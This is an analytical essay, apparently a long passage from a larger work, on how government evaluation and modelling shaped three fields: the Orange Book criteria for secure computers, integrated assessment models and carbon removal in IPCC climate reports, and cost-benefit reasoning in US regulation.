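Digital Equipment, a major computer manufacturer, spent most of the 1980s on a security kernel for its VAX computers. It kept the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, off the company network. A prototype was running by 1984, and customers began full trials in late 1989. The developers were confident the kernel could earn an A1 rating. Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the project in 1990 because he didn't think enough people would buy it. The hardware had become slow and expensive by then, the kernel didn't support Ethernet, and customers were moving from shared computers to workstations. Export controls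 would also have made it hard to sell, even to NATO allies.

Government buyers contributed to the problem by asking for high security in their calls for bids, then waiving or weakening the requirement. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which long development and evaluation made secure products expensive and outdated, so few customers bought them, which further raised the cost per unit.

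Some of the ideas had also failed for technical reasons. The Naval Research Laboratory tried a military email system based on the Bell-LaPadula model and found it almost unusable. In 1985 John McLean, a researcher there, described an imaginary "System Z" that responds to any request by downgrading every user and file to the lowest security level. McLean claimed that this system would still be secure under Bell and LaPadula's theorem, but whether this refutes the model is disputed.

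The centre turned to the lower classes, with the slogan "C2 by '92". A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and evaluations increased. New projects aimed at B2 or above stopped. The range of work narrowed, although the government had wanted the opposite. Customers' reluctance to buy and practical problems with the model explain this collapse better than the criteria do, but the criteria are more useful for explaining why so much work had gone into that one model.

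### What a business wants from a computer

In 1987 David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published a comparison of military and commercial security policies. They argued that businesses usually care more about preventing improper changes to data than about keeping it secret. Improper changes include those made by people who are allowed to use the system, according to *Access Control*, a set of 2006 lecture slides from Purdue University.

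A clerk who enters payments to suppliers could add one to a friend's company. If the clerk and the payments file have the same security level, both Bell-LaPadula rules allow the change. Companies try to prevent this kind of fraud by having one employee order the goods, another confirm that they have arrived and a third pay the bill. The National Research Council found that the Orange Book gave only weak support for separating duties in this way and put too little emphasis on the integrity of information.

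The Orange Book did address some improper changes. Chokhani (1992) describes its focus as protecting information from disclosure and the system's own resources from modification. An evaluated computer was therefore supposed to stop the clerk from tampering with the operating system, but not from entering a false payment.

MITRE had already modelled integrity in the early 1970s, and SRI had included it in the design of a secure operating system. Military funding had therefore not kept integrity out of research, but secrecy was always more prominent, and the Orange Book then made secrecy what companies had to demonstrate.

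That October the centre co-sponsored a workshop in response to Clark and Wilson's paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Clark and Wilson presented a new version of their model at a second workshop in January 1989. According to the Purdue slides, their paper shifted the field's focus away from military access rules and has been cited more than 400 times. Researchers had reopened the question within a few months, with help from the organisation whose framing they were criticising. But the official criteria did not change nearly as quickly, and the National Research Council was still complaining about them in 1991.

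Another gap was networking. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls that the seven classes were explicitly meant for standalone computers. As late as 1996, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to machines with no network connection and disabled floppy drives, a setup few customers probably wanted.

### Separating the functions from the evidence

Other countries did more than American critics to change the criteria. Britain, Germany, France and others set up their own evaluation schemes, partly because the American centre accepted only American companies' products. British critics in particular disliked that the Orange Book tied security functions to assurance, the evidence that the functions work. A product could reach a higher class only by offering both, so a simple device with excellent evidence that it did its one job correctly had no suitable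 class.

The international Common Criteria, which Lipner says countries signed in 1999, mostly follow the European approach. They let people specify what a product should do separately from how strong the evidence must be. One of the people behind the Orange Book, quoted anonymously by MacKenzie and Pottinger, had objected to similar American proposals because buyers would "pick and choose" and get hurt. A single scale had at least been easy for a manager to understand.

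The Common Criteria allowed evaluators to consider a much wider range of products and security needs, but the early evaluations were much like the old ones, with extensive design documents and frequent rulings on what the criteria meant. In the late 1990s, independent experts started to publish flaws in commercial software, and it became clear that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others, even though companies had spent years answering questions to get them evaluated.

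Some participating countries began to doubt the process around 2005. They eventually replaced the detailed examinations with narrow specifications of particular features and tests that those features worked. In 2014 the American scheme concluded that evaluating whole operating systems wasn't worth the cost. Governments could evaluate more kinds of product under the new approach but checked less of each one.

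### Who would pay for proofs

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, though he credits it with making companies more aware of security. Most major manufacturers had their operating systems evaluated at C2, and the features C2 required are now common. Lipner leaves open whether companies would have added them anyway. His claim about blind alleys is also a participant's judgement, since he doesn't measure how much research went into them or what the researchers would have done instead.

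Government money did more good in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification. Lipner doesn't list it among the blind alleys. It had very few commercial customers. Banks and civilian agencies didn't think they faced enemies as dangerous as the military's, and were mostly content with the kind of protection C2 offered. Government agencies paid for the work for years without getting a finished product. Work on PSOS, SRI's secure operating system, began in 1973 and produced a 400-page specification, but a 1980 report suggested that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system". A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35% to 40% of a kernel before the work ended. MacKenzie and Pottinger conclude that security was the leading early use of formal verification, especially in the United States. They hoped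 that the skills would carry over to safety-critical systems such as aircraft controls.

Grants let people work on problems that no customer would pay them to solve, whereas evaluation required companies to use one of three approved sets of verification tools. The tools' developers had to adapt them to Multics, the ageing time-sharing system that the centre used. The approved tools also became subject to export controls. Walker, who had made verification his main research priority, complained that this had "burned up everybody's energy" without advancing the technology.

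Researchers eventually proved a whole kernel correct, the kind of proof that the Orange Book's drafters had put off. Heiser and Elphinstone, who worked on the seL4 kernel in Australia, describe it as the first operating-system kernel with a complete formal verification of its implementation. The US military also resumed funding such research. According to CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre, the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme showed that formal methods could effectively secure military systems. A newer programme, described in the U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*, aims to make the methods usable by ordinary engineers, few of whom were among the 200 specialists of the early 1980s.

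## Climate mitigation models and the range of policies considered

Climate modellers became influential by answering governments' repeated questions about how to limit global warming and what it would cost. No government graded their models as the American military graded secure computers. Their main tool is the integrated assessment model, which links simplified versions of the economy, the energy system, land use and the climate. By 2014, most modelled scenarios that kept warming below 2°C relied on people eventually removing more carbon dioxide from the air than they emitted, mainly with a technology that hardly existed. Critics argue that this reliance crowded out other policies governments might have considered.

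### Why paying later looks cheap

In *Q&A*, a guide for the website Carbon Brief, Evans and Hausfather (2018) distinguish two types of model. Simple models compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming, a form of the cost-benefit analysis that government economists use elsewhere. The complex models that now dominate climate assessments usually start from a temperature target and calculate the cheapest way to meet it.

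1. Modellers choose assumptions about population, economic growth and the cost of each technology.
2. The model calculates how much energy and food people will want. More people and higher incomes generally mean more of both.
3. It meets that demand with the cheapest mix of fuels, machines and land.
4. A simple climate model converts the resulting emissions into warming.
5. If the result misses the target, modellers add a policy, usually a price on carbon, and the cheapest mix changes.

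The results depend heavily on the models' assumptions. In one comparison of six models, three projected more renewable energy use with no climate policy than two others projected with warming kept below 2°C.

The discount rate, one of these assumptions, sets how much less a cost counts for each year it lies in the future. Suppose it costs $100 to avoid emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide today, or $300 to remove it from the air in 60 years. At a yearly discount rate r, the removal counts as costing $300/(1 + r)⁶⁰ today.

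| Discount rate | Cost of removal in today's money | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $300 | Cut now |
| 1% | $165 | Cut now |
| 2% | $91 | Remove later |
| 3% | $51 | Remove later |
| 5% | $16 | Remove later |

These invented prices illustrate a real pattern. The choice changes at a discount rate of about 1.85%. At 5%, removal could cost more than $1,800 a tonne and still look cheaper.

The sum leaves out the damage from warming before the tonne is removed and the risk that it is never removed. If the target applies only to the temperature in 2100, the tonne can warm the planet for 60 years without violating the target, and Evans and Hausfather note that complex models generally don't count the economic damage from warming. Investing $16 at 5% would yield $300 in 60 years, but the model doesn't ensure that anyone will set the money aside or that the machines will work.

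Besides discounting, models include removal because methane from farming and some emissions from industry and transport are very hard to eliminate and may have to be offset. *Betting on negative emissions* (Fuss, Canadell and colleagues, 2014) also cites a comparison of ten physical models of the Earth, which contain no economics. Two-thirds of them required net removal later this century. But those models work backwards from a chosen path for carbon dioxide in the air, so whether they require removal depends partly on that path.

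### From four scenarios to the centre of the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research for governments and does none of its own. For its first report, in 1990, it needed projections of emissions to feed into climate models, so an expert group wrote four. In 2000 the IPCC published 40, produced with six integrated assessment models. This kind of modelling began with *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of population and resources.

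*Anticipating futures through models* (van Beek et al., 2020) uses documents and interviews to trace five phases between 1970 and 2015, in each of which modellers adapted to what policymakers wanted to know. It credits this to the models' breadth and flexibility and to the modellers' efforts to be useful. Detlef van Vuuren, a co-author, is himself a leading modeller. But *Organising Policy-Relevant Knowledge for Climate Action* (Cointe, Cassen and Nadaï, 2019) gives a similar account, in which modellers worked their way into an influential position while the IPCC's demands helped turn them into a community.

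Climate modellers at first mostly used scenarios to explore what would happen if the world developed in a certain way. Later, they increasingly started from a temperature limit and worked out how to meet it, which made their choice of methods much more important to politicians.

In 2006 the IPCC stopped commissioning scenarios and left the job to researchers. *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* (Nappo, 2026) reports that people had objected to a conflict of interest in the IPCC both creating and assessing scenarios. Modellers formed a consortium to take over the work. But *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a critical study of the IPCC, points out that two of the consortium's three founders had worked on the IPCC's 2000 scenarios.

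### Forty-four authors

Hughes and Paterson (2017), in *Narrowing the climate field*, studied who wrote the mitigation volume of the IPCC's fifth assessment, published in 2014. They gathered CVs for nearly all of its 279 authors, counted how often the volume cited each of them, and mapped who had written papers with whom. They also sent a survey to 275 people and got 62 replies.

They picked out 44 authors, the 20 who did most to connect the network plus everyone with more than 15 papers cited. Thirty-nine of the 44 were men, 27 were European and 17 were economists. Thirty had worked on an earlier IPCC report, although newcomers made up 73% of authors across the whole fifth assessment. Thirty-four had worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre in Austria, or had written with someone who had. The volume cited no papers by 71 of its authors,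 including almost half of those from the global South.

The IPCC's organisers encourage authors to publish papers that fill gaps they notice while assessing the literature. Among respondents from the group of 44, 67% had done this for the fifth assessment and 92% were doing it for the next. The figure for other respondents was 46%. One author objected at a meeting that the IPCC should not skew research in this way.

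The survey percentages are consistent with eight and eleven people out of twelve, so they may rest on very few replies. Hughes and Paterson chose the 44 partly for their citations, so it's unsurprising that the volume cited them a lot. The study covers a single report and counts authors rather than policies, so it can't show narrowing over time, despite its title. It does show how the same people could produce research, assess it and learn what to produce next.

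Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam (2024) provide the missing comparison over time in *Past peak prominence*, which analyses all 33,585 references in the six mitigation reports published up to 2022. On average, 10.2% were to work by integrated assessment modellers, three to eight times the modellers' share of mitigation research. This is probably an overestimate, because the paper counts everything these researchers wrote as modelling research.

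Modelling was even more prominent in the summaries for policymakers, whose text governments have to approve. From the third report on, chapters that relied heavily on modelling made up about 14% of the reports but received 29% of the summaries' citations. Gusheva and colleagues suggest that governments may find global results easier to accept because they don't specify what any particular country should do. Another possible explanation they mention is that these chapters come early in the reports and so get more negotiating time.

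### How carbon removal got in

The most common technology in the models' results is bioenergy with carbon capture and storage. Farmers grow crops that absorb carbon dioxide, a power station burns them, and equipment captures the gas and buries it. In principle, this produces energy while removing carbon.

*The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) traces the rise of bioenergy with carbon capture to a 2007 meeting where experts were planning new standard pathways for climate research. Each pathway is named after the extra heat that the atmosphere would trap in 2100, and the experts had to choose between 2.9 and 2.6 watts per square metre for the lowest one. Both candidates assumed steep cuts in emissions, but the 2.6 pathway followed them with a huge expansion of bioenergy with carbon capture. Only one team had produced such a pathway, and its members doubted that it was technically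 feasible.

Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and others argued that leaving out the 2.6 pathway would itself be a political act, because it would exclude that future from assessment. The European Union was also asking modellers about very low emissions. The pathway was included after a special committee checked its logic and calculations and other teams reproduced it, all relying on the same technology. Earlier scenarios had emphasised social plausibility, but this one had to pass a test of whether its calculations worked.

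By the IPCC's fifth assessment, nearly all of the most ambitious scenarios included carbon dioxide removal. Fuss and colleagues counted 116 scenarios in the IPCC's database that were consistent with keeping warming below 2°C. In 101 of them (87%), emissions were net negative in the second half of the century, meaning that people removed more carbon dioxide than they emitted. Some scenarios removed 1,000 billion tonnes or more over the century. Without removal, the world could emit no more than about 1,200 billion tonnes from 2015 onwards to have a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C.

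The count of 101 is correct, but it can't be read as an 87% chance that the world will need net removal because, as Nappo explains, a database of whatever modelling teams submitted doesn't give probabilities. "Require" is also a little strong when Fuss and colleagues write that the scenarios "require" net negative emissions. Van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that modellers can call a technology necessary only after trying to meet the target without it, and that even failure shows only that their model can't meet it. Some scenarios stayed below 2°C with little or no net removal, but they cost substantially more.

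Fuss and colleagues warned about this reliance on removal and wrote that they were not calling for large-scale deployment. Two of them, Nebojsa Nakicenovic and Pete Smith, belonged to Hughes and Paterson's group of 44, so not everyone at the centre of the field defended its results.

### Exploring a future or helping to make it

Beck and Mahony argue that pathways have "world-making" power. The 2.6 pathway began as one team's exploratory exercise, then became evidence that the 2°C target was still feasible, and so supported the Paris Agreement of 2015. In their account, it normalized ideas such as exceeding a temperature limit and later returning below it, and may have given carbon removal priority over faster emissions cuts. An advisory council of European science academies was worried enough to recommend that the EU not base its long-term energy scenarios on carbon removal technologies.

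Modellers reply that they explore options rather than recommend them. Van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that the aim was neither to forecast the future nor to provide "blueprints that tell policymakers what to do". He said the models themselves had helped reveal the drawbacks of bioenergy by showing how much forest and other land it might affect.

Both sides could be right, because van Vuuren describes what modellers intend and Beck and Mahony describe what happens once others use the results. *Scenarios* notes that a paper's original caveats often get lost as its scenarios spread. A minister who reads that nearly every route to 2°C includes carbon removal probably won't ask about routes that nobody modelled.

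It is harder to show that the pathway changed what governments did. European policymakers wanted a very low pathway before the IPCC adopted one, so the demand came at least partly from politics. *The Co-Evolution of Technological Promises, Modelling, Policies and Climate Change Targets* (McLaren and Markusson, 2020) describes targets, models and hopes for new technology developing together since the 1980s, with nuclear power an early hope and carbon removal a later one. Governments that found fast cuts too painful might have turned to another promise if the models had not included carbon removal.

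The effect on research is more plausible. Steve Pye, an energy researcher at University College London, told Carbon Brief that because carbon removal had "dealt with the challenge", modellers put too little effort into ways of using less energy. There is no sign that they had tried this work and found it fruitless. Critics cited in *Scenarios* say that the models represent new technology better than changes in how people live, and rarely include economies that stop growing. A model needs a cost for every option, and the cost of a power station is much easier to estimate than the cost of changing how much travel people consider normal.

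### Who reopened the assumptions

Governments prompted the first big change. Planet Politics' *Writing the meaning of climate change together and alone* notes that they used the Paris Agreement to request a special IPCC report on warming of 1.5°C, which came out in 2018. The stricter target initially made the models rely even more on carbon dioxide removal. In all of one set of 1.5°C scenarios from six models, warming passed 1.5°C before coming back down, and emissions were net negative late in the century.

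But by then the reliance on removal was controversial, partly because of critics outside modelling. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, a senior IPCC scientist, acknowledged that the fifth assessment had included negative emissions "not in a fully transparent way". According to Beck and Mahony, the IPCC planned to assess in its 1.5°C report whether the technologies that models relied on were feasible, and what governance, finance and behaviour changes they would need.

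Modellers also reopened the question themselves. In 2018 Arnulf Grubler and colleagues published a scenario that limited warming to 1.5°C through much lower energy demand, without bioenergy with carbon capture. Grubler worked at IIASA, the institute at the centre of Hughes and Paterson's network. This suggests that modellers could have explored such a route earlier by using different assumptions. However, a low-demand future can be as speculative as carbon removal. Céline Guivarch, a French modeller, warned in Carbon Brief that a path feasible in a model may prove quite unfeasible in the real world.

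The sixth assessment's mitigation report, published in 2022, highlighted five illustrative pathways with different strategies for reaching similar temperature goals. Some of the ambitious scenarios in its wider collection relied mostly on renewable energy, and others on changes in behaviour or on bioenergy with carbon capture. Modelling accounted for at least a tenth of the references in over 60% of the fifth report's chapters but in only 20% of the sixth's, although the number of references to modelling rose.

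An IPCC expert meeting had recommended including critics of the models among the authors, and the sixth report gave more space to other subjects. Gusheva and colleagues think the faster growth of other mitigation research is a likelier explanation for this than the recommendation. If so, the IPCC was mostly following a change in the literature and wasn't forced to broaden its coverage.

More recent proposals have come from both modellers and outsiders. In *Transformative pathways*, Braunreiter, van Beek, van Vuuren and colleagues (2021) suggested using models to support wider public debate about which futures people want. A model that only minimises total cost does not account for who pays it or who caused the emissions. For *Expert perspectives on incorporating justice considerations into integrated assessment modelling*, Low, Brutschin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 39 experts about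 how to bring justice into the models. The options included changing what the models represent and opening them to other disciplines and users.

The IPCC now accepts any scenario that contains the required data and matches past observations reasonably well. Nappo argues that this hands-off approach protects the organisation's neutrality but leaves important possibilities unexplored, because the IPCC doesn't choose which questions the scenarios should answer. The entry requirements also suit integrated assessment models, so teams with other kinds of model must do extra work to take part. One proposal is to return to a structured collection, in which somebody decides beforehand which futures the scenarios should cover. Nappo leans towards reform but warns of risks. If the IPCC made that decision itself, it would face the same charge of conflict of interest that led it to give up commissioning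 scenarios in 2006.

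## Economists in US policy offices

American economists had a wider effect than climate modellers, who worked out the cost of targets that governments had chosen, because from the 1960s much of the federal government adopted economists' way of deciding which targets were worth having. In *Thinking like an Economist* (2022), the sociologist Elizabeth Popp Berman calls this the "economic style of reasoning". It consists of a few habits from introductory microeconomics, the study of how people and firms make choices. Someone using it simplifies a problem into a model, puts numbers on the costs and benefits, and looks for incentives and trade-offs.

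Berman's history suggests that economists gained influence once their work became routine office calculation. We would expect the opposite if measurement made a field lose influence over how people frame problems.

### A budget method leaves the Pentagon

In the 1950s the RAND Corporation, a California think tank, employed economists to advise the Air Force on defending against a Soviet attack as cheaply as possible. Its staff and consultants included Kenneth Arrow and James Buchanan, according to the Jain Family Institute's *Beth Popp Berman*. The Air Force did not always welcome the advice. It threatened RAND's contracts, and the economists began selling their services elsewhere in government, as Marshall Steinbaum, an economist at the University of Utah, retells the story in *When It Comes to the History of Economics*.

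Robert McNamara made the most use of the economists' work. He became defence secretary in 1961 and brought in Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics department. Hitch introduced the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System, which grouped spending by purpose. An ordinary budget would list the Air Force's bombers and the Navy's submarines separately, but Hitch's system put both under deterring a nuclear attack, and analysts estimated how much deterrence each would buy per dollar. In 1965 President Johnson told the rest of the federal government to budget in the same way.

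Few agencies took to the budgeting system, as a review from the Cato Institute notes, and the government gave it up in 1971. But agencies had already set up planning offices and hired economists to run them, and the offices stayed. Universities founded schools of public policy to train analysts, with microeconomics and cost-benefit analysis among the core courses. New research organisations such as the Urban Institute hired the graduates, as did the Congressional Budget Office, created in 1974. By then this style of analysis no longer depended on the budgeting system, because the offices wanted trained analysts and the schools produced them.

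A second group of economists asked how government should regulate markets. They worked through law schools, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Brookings Institution, another think tank. John Meyer called his idea of deregulating the railways "heretical" in 1959, but by the 1980s it was conventional wisdom. Berman's *The Limits of “Thinking like an Economist”* describes the typical member of both groups as a centrist, technocratic Democrat. Most of them wanted government to work better, and they built most of these institutions before Ronald Reagan took office.

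### The plant and the town

Hitch's method compares ways of reaching a goal that somebody has already chosen. A cost-benefit test goes further and asks whether the goal is worth reaching. Suppose that a chemical plant makes a poor town's tap water undrinkable, so that residents spend $10 million a year on bottled water and filters. Cleaning up the discharge would cost the plant's owners $12 million a year. If those are the only effects, the test works like this:

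1. Benefits of a rule requiring the clean-up: $10 million.
2. Costs: $12 million.
3. Net benefit: $10 million − $12 million = −$2 million, so the government should reject the rule.

The usual justification comes from the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. The Kaldor-Hicks criterion requires only that the winners could compensate the losers. Without the rule, the owners could pay the town $11 million a year, and both sides would be better off than with it. But the owners don't have to pay, and in this example the residents go on buying bottled water. In a series of posts replying to a New Yorker review, Berman (2022) says that in practice people use the criterion to set aside the question of who gets what.

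A resident might object that nobody has the right to foul other people's drinking water. That claim is just as strong whether the clean-up costs $9 million or $12 million, but the result of the test changes. An analyst could try to include the right by asking what residents would pay to have it respected. But poor people can't pay as much as rich people, so their right would count for less.

Equality is missing for a simpler reason, which is that the test counts a dollar the same whoever receives it.

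Universal provision raises a different problem, because the argument that citizens should share one system as a matter of citizenship has no obvious dollar value. If a health programme is meant to get care to people who can't afford it, the cheapest design checks incomes and excludes everyone else. Senator Ted Kennedy's 1971 bill offered free care to all on the ground that health care was a right. As J. W. Mason recounts in Jacobin (2022), later Democratic plans, from the Carter years to Obama's Affordable Care Act, tried to repair the market for health insurance instead.

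Supporters of the test have a good answer to some of this. The economist Donald Boudreaux, in Cafe Hayek's *A Review of Elizabeth Popp Berman’s “Thinking Like an Economist”* (2023), accepts that rejecting policies whose costs exceed their benefits is a value judgement, but thinks it fits liberal and democratic norms. Money is also limited. If the same $12 million would spare another poor town $30 million in damage, saying that both towns have a right to clean water doesn't help anyone choose between them. Even Berman's defence of absolute claims is partly practical. The legal historian Kunal Parker points out in Jotwell that she recommends them as "politically useful", which seems similar to the reasoning she wants people to resist.

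### Forty years of instructions

Reagan made the test a general requirement for regulators. Executive Order 12291, issued in February 1981, barred agencies from regulating unless the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs. Agencies had to send an analysis of every major rule, generally one with an annual effect of $100 million or more, to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff. The order applied only as far as the law allowed. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, for example, regulators had to set national air standards on health grounds alone, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that they could not consider cost.

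Leaving costs out had been deliberate. Berman explains in an interview with Grossmann (2022), *Did economists move Democrats to the right?*, that the laws' supporters thought absolute goals would make it harder for industry to control the regulators. By 1990 Congress had chosen a different approach for acid rain, capping total emissions from power plants and letting their owners trade permits, so that whoever could cut pollution most cheaply would do most of the cutting. Berman thinks this programme worked well, but she objects that treating pollution purely as an unpriced cost gives up the moral force of saying that it is wrong.

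President Clinton replaced Reagan's order in 1993 but kept the reviews. Benefits now only had to "justify" costs, and agencies could consider fairness. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its detailed instructions, Circular A-4, in 2003. OMB's *Issuance of Revised OMB Circular No. A-4, “Regulatory Analysis”* (2023) announced a new version, still based on Clinton's order. Among other changes, the new version let agencies give more weight to a dollar that goes to a poorer person.

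The reasoning is that an extra $100 matters more to someone who has little. The 2023 guidance put a number on this:

weight = (median income / group's income)^1.4

If median income is $80,000, the result for the chemical plant reverses.

| | Income | Unweighted | Weight | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' savings | $40,000 | $10 million | 2.64 | $26.4 million |
| Owners' costs | $160,000 | −$12 million | 0.38 | −$4.5 million |
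| **Net benefit** | | **−$2 million** | | **about $22 million** |

A cost-benefit test can therefore express one kind of equality, and leaving it out is a choice. The Green Book, the British government's guidance, also provides for weights. These weights don't create a right, because a sufficiently expensive clean-up would still fail the weighted test.

The weights are hard to apply because an agency has to know the incomes of the people who gain and lose, including those who pay more when a company raises its prices. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) examines the modelling and data problems this causes. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), by a former Food and Drug Administration analyst, acknowledges that little is known about what an extra dollar is worth to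 the very rich or the very poor, so analysts have to stop adjusting the weights at some arbitrary income. The same former FDA analyst helped produce the first weighted analysis published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, in 2024.

The new Circular A-4 was in force only briefly. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, it applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules only from January 2025. The Trump administration withdrew it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version. In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) did the same for a companion document on federal programmes, restoring the 1992 text.

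The return to the 2003 circular also raised the discount rates agencies use, from 2% in the 2023 version to 3% and 7%. A benefit of $100 in thirty years is worth $55 today at 2% and $13 at 7%, so the choice of rate matters a great deal when agencies assess a rule that prevents slow damage. Economists can argue for any of these rates, but the president's budget office decides which one agencies use.

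### Three routes, and whose economics took them

Daniel Hirschman and Berman describe three ways economists influence policy in *Do Economists Make Policies?* (2014). The most familiar is professional authority, when politicians defer to economists because they are economists. The second is institutional position, when economists hold posts with power over decisions, as they do at the Federal Reserve. The third is what Hirschman and Berman call cognitive infrastructure, which covers both ways of reasoning that other people pick up and devices, such as cost-benefit formulas or official statistics, that have the reasoning built in.

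Economists' professional authority has been surprisingly weak. More than 3,500 economists signed an open letter in favour of a carbon tax, but Steinbaum notes that the Biden administration left the tax out of its climate policy. In 2026, Merchant's *Are Economists Going the Way of the Dinosaur?* described a profession whose standing was falling after seventy comfortable years. Economists' tools don't depend on that standing, since a lawyer who has never met an economist still has to fill in the agency's impact analysis. In a 2015 summary for a blog run by Oxford University Press, Hirschman and Berman argue that policymakers can ignore economists' advice and still think of schools as investments in human capital. Carol Weiss would have recognised this as conceptual use of research, though it came about through a routine procedure.

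Not all economists gained from this. Berman says the style is closer to "econ 101" than to the work of economists with doctorates, and in some areas it displaced other economists. Steinbaum's best example is *Fair Competition* (1953), in which Joel Dirlam and Alfred Kahn argued that large oil refiners used their control over petrol stations to shut out smaller refiners, who were usually the ones cutting prices. This was an economic argument for protecting small businesses, but after the style took over antitrust in the 1970s, people remembered that position mostly as sentiment about small shops. Steinbaum finds much the same analysis in a leading economics journal in 2014.

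A simplified version of economics therefore gained more influence than the economics profession did. Measurement helped it spread, because an office can repeat a calculation after the person who designed it has left. Measurement also made the framing hard to change, even for economists. Those who wanted income weights had a theory and a formula, but they needed the budget office to rewrite its instructions. The next administration could reverse that change within weeks of taking office.

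### Was it the reasoning or the politics?

Berman claims in her subtitle that efficiency replaced equality, but Parker doubts that equality was the earlier aim. By Berman's own account, antitrust lawyers mainly wanted to win cases, and New Deal regulators often wanted stable markets. Johnson's social programmes did aim at some kind of equality, but elsewhere the older aims were mixed. The economic style of reasoning therefore narrowed the reasons officials gave for their decisions without necessarily making those decisions less equal.

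Mason thinks Berman concedes too much to economists by letting them claim the word "efficiency". An efficient refrigerator uses less electricity to keep food cold, which anyone can check with a meter. Economists call a market efficient when nobody can gain without someone else losing, and proving this requires a model with many assumptions. People confuse the two meanings. Mason observes that early environmental regulators wanted strict rules because they expected them to work, while some of their opponents simply preferred markets.

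Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, raised the explanation most favourable to economists, that their ideas won because they were better. On this view, research showed that the aggressive antitrust enforcement of the mid-twentieth century had raised prices. Steinbaum calls this a fantasy, and says that the economists who took over antitrust relied on theory and looked down on their predecessors' attachment to evidence. Whoever is right about antitrust, policy failure can't explain what happened to universal health insurance, because Congress never passed Kennedy's bill and its effects could not be observed.

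Politics is a more serious rival explanation. Unions weakened, business organised, and Republicans won elections. Phenomenal World (2022) discusses Berman's book alongside labour histories that blame union leaders for compromising with management, and Paul Sabin's *Public Citizens*, in which liberal lawyers attacked the regulatory state from the left. Governments in other rich countries also moved towards formal, quantitative methods, and Berman told Grossmann that a trend like this was probably coming anyway. She says the new ideas gained favour during these broader changes and then made them harder to resist, because Democrats had given up much of their language of rights and universal benefits.

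That modest version is convincing, but Berman's before-and-after examples can't show how much the style contributed, because the country's politics changed along with its policy analysts between the Clean Air Act of 1970 and the acid rain programme of 1990. Berman finds that the Reagan administration used economic arguments when they supported what it already wanted and dropped them when they didn't, which suggests that a government with firm aims can limit the style's influence. Democrats were less selective, so the style probably constrained them more.

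Some Democrats later tried to bypass the economists. Campaigners for cancelling student debt appealed to the public, and the Biden administration cancelled a good deal of the debt over many economists' objections, although the Supreme Court struck down its largest plan in 2023. Policy schools were changing more slowly, but Berman told Grossmann in 2022 that they had begun to pay much more attention to equality, partly because their students wanted them to.
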